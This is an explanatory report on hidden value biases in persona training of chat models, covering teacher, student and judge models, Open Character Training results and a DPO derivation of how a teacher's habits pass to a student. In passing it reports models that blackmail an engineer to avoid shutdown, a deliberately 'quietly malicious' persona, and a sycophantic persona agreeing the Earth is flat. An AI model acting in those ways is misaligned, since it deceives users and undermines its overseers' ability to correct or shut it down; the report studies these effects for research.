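# Hidden value biases in persona training, and how to test for the bias of the model that writes the data

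## How a persona is trained and where unintended values can enter

Persona training, or character training, is the part of a chat model's development that gives it a personality. A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, after which it can write as many different characters. Further training settles it on one character, usually a helpful assistant. That character is the model's persona, meaning the traits, values and manner of speaking that show in its answers on any subject. Developers commonly produce it by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on text that a language model has written in character, and such text can carry values that nobody asked for. For example, a model trained for humour may become more deferential as well as funnier. The deference may come from the model that wrote the training text, the training recipe, the wording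 of the trait or the model being trained, and the remedy depends on the source.

A persona is easiest to see when the content of an answer stays the same. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of a textbook on fine-tuning, compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with versions trained on several narrow personalities. When asked where to buy steroids, every version refuses, each in its own voice.

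A developer could get a similar effect by putting a description of the character in a prompt before every conversation. Lambert reports that training holds up better because it changes the model itself and leaves a stable default. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) gives another reason for training: a model's traits determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations and to the range of views people hold. This durability also makes mistakes harder to fix, because a trained value that makes a model preachy is stored in the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and can't be read and deleted like a line in a prompt.

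### The parts of a pipeline

A persona-training pipeline is the procedure that turns a written description of a character into a fine-tuned model, including the prompts, the data generation and the stages of training. The examples below all use an invented company that wants a playful assistant.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution | The written list of statements that describes the character | "I enjoy wordplay and look for the funny side of everyday trouble." |
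| Teacher model | The model that writes the training responses | A large model answers 5,000 questions as the playful character. |
| Student model | The model that the developer fine-tunes on those responses | A small open model trains on the 5,000 answers. |
| Judge model | A model that scores or compares responses | A third model rates each answer for playfulness from 1 to 10. |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training the student to reproduce given responses | The student learns to predict each next word of the teacher's joke. |
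| Preference pair | Two responses to one prompt, a chosen one and a rejected one | The teacher's joke is the chosen response and a flat answer the rejected one. |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Training that makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones | After training, the joke has become likelier compared with the flat answer. |
| LoRA adapter | A small set of added weights that training changes while the original model stays fixed | The company ships the playful persona as a small file and can detach it again. |
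| Distillation | Training one model on another's outputs so that it takes on the other's abilities or manner | A small model learns algebra from a large model's worked solutions. |

One model can fill several of these roles. Judges score responses during training, to select or reward them, and after training, to measure the results.

### One prompt on its way through

Suppose one of the company's prompts reads: "My brother has owed me £300 since March. Should I bring it up at his birthday dinner?" Unintended values can enter the finished model's answer through the wording of the constitution, the teacher's habits, the student's existing dispositions, the training procedure and the judge.

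Unintended values can first enter through the wording of the persona description. Looking for "the funny side of everyday trouble" means treating a debt between brothers as comedy, which already suggests that the debt is not serious. Vague wording can also let values in, because the model that writes the training responses has to interpret it. One trait on Anthropic's 2024 list has Claude express disagreement with views it thinks "unethical, extreme, or factually mistaken", but doesn't define "extreme", so the model decides which views are extreme each time it writes a response.

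The teacher then answers the question in character. For example, it might make a pun about interest, apologise for joking about money, and advise waiting until after the party. The constitution required only the pun. The apology and the preference for avoiding a scene come from the teacher, but the student trains on the whole answer because nothing in the text separates the trait from the rest.

Anthropic's researchers evidently think the choice of teacher matters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe training data meant to stop models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They chose Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude Opus 4 to write one dataset because Opus 4 was more prone to such actions. They based this choice on how the two models themselves behave. Finding out what a student would have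 learned from Opus 4 would require having both models write the same dataset.

The student model already has a character before persona training begins. In a post about how open models represent personas, Anthropic concedes that even the people who shape the assistant character do not fully know what it is, because countless associations in the training data go into it. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, human-like behaviour appears to be the default, so developers do not have to instil it. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one test scenario when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on playful answers may bring out whatever character the student associates with playfulness, which could be a kindly uncle or an entertainer who cannot bear to displease anyone.

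The training procedure can also introduce unintended values through the choice of prompts, the way responses are paired, and the text the student writes for itself. If the prompts are all about family quarrels, the student learns a lot about how to respond to quarrels. Open Character Training, a public pipeline with one teacher, three students and eleven personas, uses the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's as the rejected one. If the teacher's answer is playful and the student's is plain, DPO acts on every difference between them, including apologies and length. Some pipelines also use introspection data, which is text in which the partly trained student describes itself or talks with a copy of itself. A slight bias from the earlier stage can then become part of the training data for the next.

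Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show how much the training procedure can matter. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of their test scenarios. They trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, filtered so that the assistant declined to do harm, and the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to act transparently and within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The best version of this method reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant declined in both datasets, so a check on behaviour alone would have passed both, but in the better one it reasoned more about its values.

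In a separate dataset, where users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, Claude rewrote each response as a last step to fit the constitution more closely. Leaving out that step raised the rate from about 1% to 19%. The developer wanted to pass on these values. I know of no reason why values it did not want could not be passed on the same way, though the experiments do not test that.

The last place unintended values can enter is the judge that filters the transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering with the preference model, the scorer from Claude's ordinary training. This worked worse than filtering with a judge model told to look for the harmful action, and they suspect the preference model was poor at recognizing good conduct in such settings.

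*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stranger case. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI encouraged with a reward, a score that training pushes the model to raise. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples that lacked the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI later found many of these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did, even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality. The bias in the reward had probably spread to the models that write training data. OpenAI caught it because people noticed an odd word and could search for it, but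 a slight lean towards deference would be harder to find because no single word marks it.

### Teacher effect, procedure effect and side effect

Return to the playful assistant. Before training, the student apologised in 10 of every 100 answers. Afterwards it apologises in 24, although the constitution never mentions apologising. Any of the entry points could be responsible:

- The constitution contains the line "I never want a joke to hurt anyone", which invites an apology after each joke.
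- The teacher apologises habitually, whatever character it plays.
- The student already leaned that way, and training it to be warmer brought the lean out.
- Most of the prompts were complaints, to which an apology is a natural reply.
- The judge preferred contrite answers when it filtered the data. Or it now counts "sorry to hear that" as an apology, and the student has hardly changed.

A side effect is any change in a disposition that the constitution did not ask for, whatever its cause, so all 14 extra apologies are a side effect. The other two terms concern causes. The teacher effect is the part of the student's change that differs when the developer replaces only the teacher model. The procedure effect is the part that appears with any constitution and any teacher.

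Four invented training runs show how these can differ. All four use the same student model, prompts and judge, and the numbers are apologies per 100 answers after training.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playful constitution | 24 | 16 |
| Sober constitution | 21 | 13 |

The teacher effect is 8 apologies, because replacing teacher A with teacher B removes 8 under either constitution. The procedure effect is 3, because every run ends at least 3 above the original 10. The remaining 3 of the 14 added apologies depend on which constitution the company used. Real results will not add up so neatly. If the playful constitution had asked for contrition, the 8 apologies would still be a teacher effect but not a side effect.

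The teacher effect measures only differences between teachers, so this arithmetic counts any habit that A and B share as part of the procedure effect. This weakness matters for almost every experiment on the subject. Two teachers that learned from the same older model, for example, could easily share a habit. The procedure effect also includes the student's own dispositions, and separating them out requires repeating the runs with a different student.

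### What developers disclose

Anthropic's 2024 account of its method briefly describes each step. Researchers wrote a list of traits. Claude then generated user messages relevant to each trait, wrote several responses to each message with the traits in view, and ranked its own responses by how well they fitted the traits. Researchers trained a preference model on those rankings and used it to train Claude. They closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour, but the training data came from Claude alone. Because Claude also ranked the data and was trained on it, an outsider cannot tell whether a tendency came from the model that wrote the data or from the model being trained.

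In February 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a noticeably more cheerful personality. *Character training*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the change as almost entirely undocumented. Lambert guesses that OpenAI could not measure the difference precisely, did not think writing it up was worth the time, or thought the details would help imitators. In the textbook, Lambert still calls character training largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

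Constitutions have become easier to inspect, at least at Anthropic. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports that a user, Richard Weiss, extracted a long character document from Claude Opus 4.5, and that Anthropic confirmed using it in training. Anthropic has now published *Claude's Constitution*, which it says directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

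The teacher is harder to identify. Kutasov and colleagues are unusually specific in naming Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer of their advice dataset, but that dataset was for an experiment. They say Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, without naming the models that wrote the data for those.

European law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) calls for the names of the models on the market whose outputs they trained on, in particular for distillation or alignment. Under the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the duty to publish a summary covers every stage of training, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover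 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers differ in how precisely they identify the models that generate their synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives only types, such as "large language models", and mentions Anthropic models that are not on the market. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, grades these summaries. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) objects that Anthropic does not list the generating models, and its *GPT 5.5* warns that OpenAI's list for GPT-5.5 may not be complete either.

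Neither company's summary lists character data separately. The European Commission does not require this, since it does not ask for an exact breakdown of data sources. A provider could fill in every field of the template without disclosing which model wrote the data used to train its assistant's personality.

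## Open Character Training: one teacher, three students, eleven personas

We know which model wrote the training data for at least one pipeline, Open Character Training. Sharan Maiya, a student whom Lambert advised, and colleagues released it in November 2025 with the code, the data and the finished models. They trained three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba and Gemma 3 4B from Google (the B stands for billions of weights). Each model learned eleven personas. A single teacher, GLM 4.5 Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote the in-character responses for all of them.

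The team chose GLM 4.5 Air as the teacher for its ability to follow instructions to impersonate a personality, which Lambert (2025) calls excellent in *Opening the black box of character training*. Lambert also reports that imprinting a character on a model was easy, but making data that matched the intention was hard, because data meant to enforce one personality easily "goes wrong in an unexpected way". The team used no other teacher, so its results cannot measure the size of a teacher effect, but they do show several places to look for one.

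### How the pipeline works

The team wrote a constitution for each persona by hand, using about ten first-person statements. The personas are sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (devoted to the good of humanity) and misaligned (quietly malicious). The statements cover more than these names suggest. For example, the humorous constitution also calls for jokes that consider other people's feelings and for humility about one's imperfections, so greater humility in a student would be an intended effect. The flourishing constitution repeats the line about "extreme" views from Anthropic's 2024 list, and GLM 4.5 Air had to interpret that line.

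The team wrote five prompts for each statement, and Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, wrote 45 more, for a total of about 500 prompts per persona. The team then added the questions from LIMA, a general-purpose training set. Many prompts are unrelated to the trait. For example, the poetic persona has to explain how to plant a tree.

GLM 4.5 Air answered these prompts with the constitution in its own prompt, inside a template shared by every persona. The template describes a unique new AI system with "a deep desire to act on the world" to achieve its goals, and it rules out disclaimers and commentary on the system's own traits. GLM 4.5 Air reasons in writing before it answers, so the team also supplied the first sentence of that reasoning, which was about wanting to match its character traits and further its goals. The team then deleted the template and the reasoning, and trained each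 student only on the questions and answers. If this wording influenced the answers, it could have affected all 33 fine-tuned models.

The student answered the same prompts without a constitution, and its answers became the rejected responses. The two responses in each pair therefore differ in which model wrote them as well as in character.

For the DPO stage the team trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64. To a weight matrix *W*, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

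*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a rank-64 correction needs about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the full 16.8 million. The team also added two penalties to the usual DPO objective. One discourages the student from drifting far from its original word choices. The other keeps the likelihood of the chosen response from falling, since DPO alone only compares it with the likelihood of the rejected one. This stage used about 6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per student and persona.

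In the second stage, the student wrote introspection data, again with the constitution in its prompt. It wrote 10,000 self-reflections in response to ten instructions, such as writing a diary entry about its beliefs or a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself, half with a prompt that left both copies free to pursue whatever they wanted and half with a prompt for reflecting on themselves. The team trained a second adapter on these 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens, by supervised fine-tuning, and merged it with the first.

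The team suspects that this stage helps because the student learns nuances and quirks "beyond the original constitution". Those are reasonable to want in a personality, but going beyond the constitution also allows values that nobody requested, including any that the student picked up from GLM 4.5 Air in the first stage.

### Offering the model two traits

To see how character had changed, the team avoided asking the models to describe themselves, because such self-reports are often unreliable. It tested revealed preferences instead, meaning preferences inferred from what a model does. Each trial goes as follows:

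1. A program draws two traits at random from a list of 144, for example "mystical" and "analytical".
2. The prompt tells the model to choose one and answer a user in that manner, without saying which it chose.
3. GLM 4.5 Air, now acting as judge, reads the answer and decides which of the two traits it shows.

The team ran about 25,000 trials per model. To check that the results were stable, it used three wordings, asking the model to choose the trait "you would most like to adopt", the one that "feels most like you", or one at random. The random choice is useful because a model with no leaning should then favour no trait.

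The team scored the trials like chess games, with Elo ratings. If trait *A* has rating *R*ₐ and trait *B* has rating *R*ᵦ, the expected chance that the model shows *A* is

*E*ₐ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A trait 200 points ahead should win 76% of the time. Each trial moves points from the loser to the winner, and moves more when the result is surprising. Each trait appears in about 350 of the 25,000 trials.

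All the constitutions describe only desired behaviour, yet training also lowered the scores of traits opposed to the persona. According to Lambert, training on the loving persona raised "gentle" and "harmonious" the most and lowered traits such as "demanding" and "blunt". The team concludes that a model learns the spirit of its constitution as well as the letter. However, the drop is partly a product of the scoring, because Elo points only move from one trait to another, so some traits have to fall whenever others rise. The scoring does not determine which traits fall, so it is reassuring that "blunt" fell rather than an unrelated trait such as "historical".

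The test also covers only the words on the list. These include "deferential", "sycophantic" and "ethical", but most describe manner, like "colloquial" or "verbose". A model could become more willing to take one side in a political argument or help with a fraud without much change in its ranking.

### Why the students grew alike

Before training, the three students favoured recognisably different traits. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. The team compared the students' trait rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the traits in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average over the three pairs of students was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

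That is a large change, and the team attributes it to character training. But the three students had the same constitution, teacher and procedure, and the teacher was also the judge.

A rough calculation shows how little the figure says about the cause. Suppose that training leaves each student's old trait scores in place and adds a shift that is the same for all three and unrelated to the old scores. If the old scores have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.44, and the shift has variance *v*, the new correlation is

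(0.44 + *v*) / (1 + *v*)

This equals 0.87 when *v* is about 3.3. The formula is for ordinary correlation, so it only approximates Spearman's. The correlation would be the same whether the whole 3.3 came from the constitution, or 2 came from the constitution and 1.3 from the teacher's idea of a loving character.

I suspect the loving constitution accounts for most of the convergence, since "gentle" and "harmonious" are practically its own words. Anyone with the trial data could check this by leaving out the traits related to that constitution and recomputing the correlation for the rest, such as "futuristic" or "technical". If the students also converged on those, the constitution would be a weaker explanation.

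Noise may also explain part of the rise. Elo scores were more spread out after training, which means the models had stronger preferences. Weak preferences are harder to measure, and measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero. The true correlation between the students before training may therefore have been higher than the measured 0.44.

GLM 4.5 Air is also the judge, and it presumably recognises gentleness more easily when a student expresses it the way GLM 4.5 Air does. The team concedes that its use of models as judges "may introduce bias and circularity" and recommends human raters and a second judge. The same concern applies to the coherence test, in which GLM 4.5 Air preferred the fully trained Llama's answers to those of a merely prompted Llama 89% of the time. The judge also preferred the full method to the first stage alone between 75% and 88% of the time. The concern is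 less serious there because both versions had trained on GLM 4.5 Air's prose.

These runs would separate the causes:

| Run | Result to look for |
| --- | --- |
| Train on the loving constitution with a second teacher | Students of different teachers resemble each other less than students of the same teacher, which indicates a teacher effect. |
| Let each student act as its own teacher | The students still converge, so a shared teacher is unnecessary. |
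| Compare all eleven personas | The same traits rise under every constitution, which points to the teacher or the procedure. |
| Have a second judge score the saved answers | The correlation drops, so the first judge produced part of it. |
| Repeat one run with a different random seed | The gap between the two runs shows how much of any difference is chance. |

Comparing the personas and adding a second judge require no new training, since the team has released the models. Neither would separate the teacher's effect from the procedure's, which would require training students with a second teacher.

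### Changes that no constitution asked for

The team also ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas and found that only the misaligned persona changed the scores notably. It expected this, because the misaligned constitution calls for misleading answers. I don't think the numbers for Qwen support the "only". These are its scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, and WinoGrande, which tests whether it can work out what an ambiguous word refers to:

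| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 54.7 | 59.5 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 |
| Loving | 47.4 | 70.0 |
| Misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 |

The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.4 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a fall of 7 points and a rise of 10. The flourishing and loving constitutions have little text in common and neither mentions pronouns, yet the two personas changed Qwen's scores by almost the same amounts. The change seems to come from the pipeline, whatever the persona, but it could equally come from GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher that wrote both datasets. It also depends on the student, because the same two personas changed Llama's and Gemma's scores on these tests by about 3 points at most.

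The sample conversations contain smaller oddities. After the introspection stage, the flourishing Llama more often softened its direct answers with phrases like "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing". Its constitution calls for directness, and the fixed text in the prompt forbids disclaimers. The sarcastic Llama began to joke about being code on a server, although the same text forbids commentary on its own character. Training on ten thousand essays about itself would plausibly have this effect on any model, which would make it a procedure effect. But the team noticed these oddities while reading samples and did not count them.

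A student can also keep its old habits after training on the teacher's data. When asked for a haiku, the original Llama nearly always wrote about winter, twilight or moonlight. After the first stage of training for the humorous persona, it still wrote about snowflakes. It didn't change the subject until after the introspection stage, when it compared its thoughts to popcorn.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained agents to avoid large gambles with money and other resources, using a copy of the student as the teacher. The student writes a response, and a frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, computes how likely it would have been to choose each word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. The four models they trained, with 9 to 31 billion weights, became more averse to risk, the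 two Gemmas much more than the two Qwens. All four also became more inclined to prefer short-term rewards, which the researchers had not intended.

An outside teacher can't have caused the taste for short-term rewards. The constitution might have, since a character that likes modest, reliable pay may well prefer to be paid soon. Dhoot and colleagues also trained students on three control constitutions, which they used to check a separate measure, the strength of the models' preferences. Preferences weakened on both Qwens, but no more than they did with the controls, so the researchers attribute the weakening to distillation in general. They compared the taste for short-term rewards only with the untrained models, so the training procedure could have caused that too.

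### Why an unwanted trait would last

Maiya's team wanted characters that would persist through attempts to talk the model out of them. The team had each model answer 500 everyday prompts, then repeated the prompts with one of eight instructions added, such as an order to stop role-playing. A classifier, a small model trained to sort texts, predicted which of the eleven personas each answer came from. Models that had the persona only in their prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal numbers as it writes, worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The fine-tuned models did best on average.

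In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in its ordinary voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the fine-tuned model continued. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines how often its label for a persona is correct with the share of that persona's answers it identifies. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among eleven personas would give about 0.09.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
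| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Introspection data clearly makes a persona more persistent. It probably does the same for any other regular pattern in the answers, such as the playful assistant's apologies. An order to stop role-playing may be less effective against the apologies than against the persona, because apologising looks like ordinary assistant behaviour rather than part of a role. The developer can remove the apologies by detaching the adapter, but this also removes the jokes.

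The classifier is meant to tell the eleven personas apart, so it would not detect a habit they all share. If GLM 4.5 Air had made every persona more deferential, the F1 score could still be 0.95.

Further training does not reliably remove a trait either. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that traits mostly persist or fade over repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data. Repeated DPO could strengthen them, unless each round started from the original model. A developer who discovers an unwanted trait after several rounds of DPO should probably restart from the original model instead of adding another round.

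The personas are less durable outside chat. The post *character trained models can struggle to generalise* describes a test of ten of the released personas on all three students. In ordinary chat, the classifier reached F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. When the same models carried out office tasks as agents, using software tools and finally sending an email, the scores on the email text were between 0.29 and 0.55. The post treats the chat scores as a reproduction of the original results, but it compares them with the "Tell me more" figures, which come from a harder test, so the close match is weaker evidence of a reproduction than it seems.

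The classifier may also account for some of the drop, since it was trained to recognise personas from chat answers and not from emails. Even so, a chat test could miss how a persona behaves in an agent, or overstate a side effect there. Nobody has checked whether unrequested traits fade in emails at the same rate as requested ones. I would not assume they do, because writing an email for an employer discourages sarcasm much more than it discourages deference.

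### Replications and larger models

The largest model in the original experiments has 8 billion parameters. The post *a list of research directions in character training* treats it as an open question whether a stronger teacher works better than letting a model teach itself. Its author believed that Maiya's team was moving to larger models.

Other papers have tried parts of the recipe. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters* covers 47 training runs on Llama 3.1 8B with five new personas. The share of hostile prompts that made the model drop its character fell from 65% to 35%. The stages ran in a different order, with introspection first and DPO last, so this is weak support for the original recipe at best. Its nine or ten random seeds per persona would be valuable in a search for side effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains a larger student, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with a different recipe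 that begins with about 13,000 to 14,300 synthetic documents per constitution and ends with reinforcement learning. *Character training side effects* builds on Open Character Training to look for harmful changes.

The most informative replication for this report is *Open Character Training*, in which the blogger mo kept GLM 4.5 Air as the teacher and added a much larger student, Llama 3.3 70B. Both the 8B and 70B models were trained on the sycophantic persona. When told that the Earth is flat, the 8B model agreed, while the 70B model praised the user's curiosity but maintained that the Earth is round.

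The preference test also suggests that the larger student kept more of its own character. The 70B model's trait rankings before and after training had a correlation of 0.70, against 0.42 for the 8B model. In the 8B model, "harmonious" rose, as one might expect from sycophancy training, but so did "mystical" and "poetic", which the sycophantic constitution doesn't mention. If larger students do keep more of their own character, a teacher's habits might also affect them less. The evidence is thin, though, because mo ran only 2,000 trials per model, about 28 per trait, and the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was judging a version of itself in half of the comparison.

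mo also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. A reward model first learned to tell GLM 4.5 Air's in-character answers from the student's plain ones, and the student then trained to raise its score. The correlation between the 8B student's old and new rankings fell to 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its answers became shorter and kept opening with the same phrases. In a second attempt, which started from the ordinary model and held it closer to its original behaviour, these tics disappeared and so did the sycophancy. mo concludes that the reward model had learned to recognise the teacher's style and not the character it was playing.

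## What a preference pair teaches when two different models wrote it

mo's reward model could learn GLM 4.5 Air's style because GLM 4.5 Air had written every in-character answer and the student every plain one. DPO uses no separate reward model, but the pairs in Open Character Training have the same division of authorship. A short calculation shows how much of the teacher such pairs would pass on if training ran to its ideal end.

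### The loss and its optimum

For a chosen response *c* and a rejected response *r* to the same prompt, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( *β* log [π(*c*)/π₀(*c*)] − *β* log [π(*r*)/π₀(*r*)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *c* becomes more likely relative to *r*, compared with the reference model. With a smaller *β*, the probabilities must move further for the same reduction in loss.

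Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution *T* and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution *S*. Write *h*(*y*) for *β* log [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] and take any two responses, *a* and *b*. The data contain *a* as chosen and *b* as rejected with probability *T*(*a*)*S*(*b*), and the reverse with probability *T*(*b*)*S*(*a*). The loss from these two cases is

−*T*(*a*)*S*(*b*) log σ(*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*)) − *T*(*b*)*S*(*a*) log σ(*h*(*b*) − *h*(*a*))

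This is the loss for predicting a biased coin, and it is lowest when the prediction matches the coin's true odds:

*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*) = log [*T*(*a*)/*S*(*a*)] − log [*T*(*b*)/*S*(*b*)]

Setting *h*(*y*) to log [*T*(*y*)/*S*(*y*)] plus a constant satisfies this for every pair of responses at once, so it minimises the whole loss. Putting the definition of *h* back in gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × (*T*(*y*)/*S*(*y*))^(1/*β*)

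*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result. In other words, DPO estimates the ratio of two distributions and multiplies the reference model by a power of that ratio.

The derivation assumes unlimited pairs for every prompt, a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, and no penalties added to the loss. It also assumes full support, meaning that every response has nonzero probability under each distribution. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes similar assumptions and tests a related result on artificial data, where the "responses" were a small set of classes. Standard DPO recovered the predicted distribution.

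The formula also requires that authorship alone determine which response is chosen. Persona pipelines that always choose the in-character response meet this condition. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), the DPO optimum generally has no such closed form when the preferences are arbitrary, as a judge's might be.

### When the teacher writes only the chosen side

In the recipe with student-written rejections, *S* is the student itself before training, which is also the reference model. At *β* = 1 the two cancel and the optimum is simply *T*: the student becomes a copy of the teacher in character. To see what it copies, compare the teacher with the constitution in its prompt and the teacher without it:

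*T*(with)/*S* = [*T*(with)/*T*(without)] × [*T*(without)/*S*]

The first factor is how the constitution changed the teacher. The second is every difference between the two models when neither is given a persona, and it would remain even if the constitution were blank.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, identical except that one includes an apology. The student apologises with probability 0.2, and the teacher with probability 0.5 under any instruction. The ratio *T*/*S* is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the apologetic answer and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the plain one. At *β* = 1 the weights are 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so the trained student apologises at the teacher's rate. At *β* = 0.5 the ratios are squared, which makes the weights 1.25 and 0.3125. The trained student then apologises with probability 0.8, well above the teacher's 0.5.

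Pan and colleagues say *β* is usually between 0.03 and 0.1, and Maiya's team used 0.1. With *β* at 0.1, the ideal student would omit the apology about four times in a million.

Real pairs do carry a lot of information about who wrote them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied pairs in which a larger model always writes the chosen response and a smaller one the rejected. If a feature appears in a share *p* of chosen responses and *q* of rejected ones, a classifier that looks only at this feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

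1/2 + |*p* − *q*|/2

For the apology, that figure is 65%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change it, because the gap comes from the models rather than the sample.

Their measurements were more extreme. With Qwen3-4B as the chosen author and Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs. Two models from the OLMo 2 family differed little in length, but on school mathematics problems a simple classifier could tell their answers apart by formatting such as bold type and hash marks. It scored 83% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and 100% for another pair of models. Within each pair, the models came from the same family and had the same prompt, whereas GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 8B have different developers and, in this pipeline, different prompts.

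Curci and colleagues measured formatting and benchmark scores, not values. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came nearer to values in *More is Less*, where they trained six models of 7 or 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. In one setup, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the student wrote the rejected ones. The loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way gave a severely harmful answer to 56% of the test requests, compared with 16% when the student wrote all the responses and a reward model picked the best and worst.

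Those runs differ in more than authorship, because only one of them used a reward model to select for safety. A fairer comparison is with a run in which the reward model picked from the answers of six similar-sized models, including the student. That run gave 26%, so much of the 40-point gap may come from the selection. The remaining 10 points could still reflect authorship. Wang and colleagues also tried to repair mixed pairs by matching length, removing formatting marks or equalising relevance. The harmful rate started at 51% and ended at 49%, 60% and 53% respectively, so the students had picked up something other than these three differences.

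Their title attributes the problem to data from many models, but Curci and colleagues found that drawing on nine generators instead of two improved average scores for three of four students. The results are compatible if the problem is how well authorship predicts the label. When GPT-4o writes every chosen response and the student writes every rejected one, authorship predicts the label perfectly. In a varied pool, the same model can write both chosen and rejected responses, so authorship is less predictive. This suggests using several teachers for persona training, though doing so would dilute only the habits that the teachers do not share.

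### When the teacher writes both sides

If one teacher writes the chosen response under the constitution and the rejected one under a different instruction, the ratio no longer includes the student's distribution. In the example, the teacher apologises half the time under both instructions, so *T*/*S* is 1 for both answers. The student therefore doesn't pick up the teacher's habit, and its own rate of apologising stays at 0.2 for any *β*.

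The idea is older than persona training. In *RLCD* (2023), Yang, Klein and colleagues had one model answer each prompt twice, for instance once as a "harmless" and once as a "harmful" assistant. They marked the harmless answer as preferred and trained a reward model on the pairs. They kept the wording of the two instructions as similar as possible to avoid unrelated biases, and found that this often mattered more than making the instructions strongly opposed. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) combined contrasting prompts with DPO-based training, and added a score because the instruction alone does not guarantee the better answer. *Persona Cartography*, the subject of the next section, switched to teacher-written pairs for personality traits.

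Text that is identical in the chosen and rejected responses cancels exactly, whereas a habit that is equally common in both cancels only on average. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes a model that reasons before speaking in character. Its developers gave the chosen and rejected responses the same reasoning, so the reasoning contributed nothing to the DPO gradient and training acted only on the spoken line.

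The two sides must also match on average within each kind of prompt. Suppose the playful teacher apologises in 70% of answers to complaints and 30% of answers to requests for advice, and the contrasting instruction reverses these figures. With equal numbers of each prompt, both sides apologise in 50% of answers overall. At *β* = 1, the ideal student's apology rate rises from 20% to 58% on complaints and falls from 20% to 4% on requests for advice, so its overall rate rises from 20% to 31%. A check for balanced apologies would miss the imbalance unless it measured each kind of prompt separately. Curci and colleagues make the same point about formatting in mathematics and code.

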